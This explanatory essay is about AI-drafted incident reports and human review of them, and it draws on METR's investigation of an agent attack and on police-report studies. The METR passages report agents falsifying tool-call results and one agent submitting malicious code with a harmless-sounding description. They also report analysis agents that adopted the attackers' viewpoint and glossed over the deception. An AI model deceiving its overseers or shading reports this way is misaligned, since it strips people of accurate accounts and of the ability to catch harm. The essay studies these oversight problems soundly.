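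The transcripts did not give a time for each action, so the researchers estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that displays the date. To test the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated them from the others. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. Most of the tests came from stretches with many known times, where estimating is easier, so the researchers also asked OpenAI for the correct times of 20 actions. Their estimates were off by at most a few minutes.

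The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol search the full set of transcripts twelve times for particular kinds of behaviour, with different instructions each time. A general search for deception missed tool-call results that agents had falsified. A dedicated search later found 96 cases of such falsification but missed others, including one the researchers already knew about. The researchers lacked the time to read much of the analysis from three of the searches.

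Another weakness was that the analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, one attacking agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewing the case suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the submission. METR saw no specific sign that its analysis agents were lying but could not rule it out.

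OpenAI also had considerable control over the investigation. It set the period to be covered, supplied all the data and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR took no fee and states where redactions affected its conclusions. It admits that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by concern that companies might stop inviting outside investigators, though it stands by its findings. METR attributes many facts to OpenAI with phrases such as "OpenAI stated", which helps readers see what it did not check itself.

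### What human reviewers notice

A person who reviews an AI's work may accept it too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite several small studies that suggest this is a risk with coding agents. Four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details of the agent's output. Seventeen developers said in interviews that they relied on spot checks instead of full reviews. Another group of researchers designed a display to help people find an agent's errors, but it improved users' confidence more than their accuracy.

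A larger test of human review used police reports. The criminologist Ian T. Adams and colleagues recruited 92 reviewers with the rank of sergeant or above, who had spent an average of 21.8 years approving reports. They made 354 assessments of 80 reports without knowing which ones an AI had helped to write. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes police use of these tools, officers had drafted 20 of the reports with Axon's Draft One.

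The reviewers did no better than chance at guessing which reports were AI-assisted. Draft One works only from a transcript of the body-camera recording, so it leaves out anything the officer saw but nobody mentioned, and the reviewers rated its reports as less complete. They also rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, with an estimated drop from the 50th to the 36th percentile. But they gave both kinds of report similar overall scores and approved about 22% of each.

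The accuracy result's p-value of 0.038 overstates the evidence because the study measured six aspects of quality. If AI made no difference and the six measures were independent, at least one would have a p-value that low about 21% of the time. The AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six, which is more persuasive, although a reviewer who dislikes a report may mark it down on everything. The ratings also measure how accurate the reports seemed to the reviewers, not how well they matched the recordings.

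The ACLU concludes that AI does not fool experienced police managers. Adams and colleagues are less reassured, because the reviewers approved some reports they had noticed were incomplete. Their reading is more relevant to incident reports, since noticing a gap helps only if the reviewer sends the report back. The study did not test automation bias directly, because the reviewers did not know which reports involved AI. They also rejected most reports, with or without AI involvement, so they were not approving them automatically.

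Reviewers need to compare a report with the record, not just read it. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a case reported by Australia's ABC News. A Draft One report stated that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. On the recording, the woman said there had been no threats. Nothing in the report's sentence would have made a reviewer suspicious. An officer found the error while testing Draft One on a past case.

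The company can measure how carefully its reviewers work by planting errors in reports. Draft One has a setting that lets administrators insert obvious errors into draft police reports, according to the Missouri Sheriffs' Association's *AI police report writing ahead proceed with caution* (2025). An obvious error tests only whether the officer read the draft. To test whether an engineer checks an incident report against the log, the company has to plant a plausible error, such as a restart time that is wrong by three minutes. It must remove every planted error before anyone relies on the report.

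A reviewer should also reach a verdict before seeing the AI checker's. Otherwise, a label such as "supported" may discourage the reviewer from opening the log.

### Hochstein's objection

Even a careful review may not help engineers understand the incident. On Surfing Complexity, Lorin Hochstein argues that people often think they understand something until they try to explain it in writing. A model's report will seem plausible to readers who don't know the details, even if it describes a nonexistent connection between two systems or omits one that mattered. Hochstein also doubts that people who use a model to save effort will put much effort into checking its report.

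Checking a report can require some of the same thinking as writing one. To trace claim 1, an engineer has to work out how a password rotation could have caused the login failures, what entries the log would contain if it had, and what else might explain the failures. An engineer who does this properly will learn more than one who only reads the draft.

But tracing deals with one claim at a time. An engineer could reach the right verdict on all seven claims without asking why api-1 and api-2 might not have received the new password, because no claim mentions it. Someone writing the explanation from scratch would be more likely to ask. Hochstein's objection is therefore stronger for explanations of cause than for counts and times, because working out counts and times teaches the writer little.

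Some incidents are also too large to investigate without AI. METR says its investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without it in the time available, and that AI helped its researchers understand the attack much faster. It also says they are less confident in that understanding than they would be for a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand. Their experience supports Hochstein on one point, since new data and further analysis led them to revise their account substantially after each return visit.

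One compromise is for a model to assemble the timeline and totals, and for an engineer to write up the cause before reading any AI draft. A second model can then check both parts against the log. This takes longer than asking a model for the whole report, so a company may want to reserve it for serious or puzzling incidents.

The engineer also has to talk to the people involved. Hochstein expects that a model drafting a report won't do this. The log shows that the on-call engineer deleted the orders table at 02:19:40, but not why the table seemed safe to delete. The reason might be a misleading table name or an outdated instruction, and either could cause the same mistake again.
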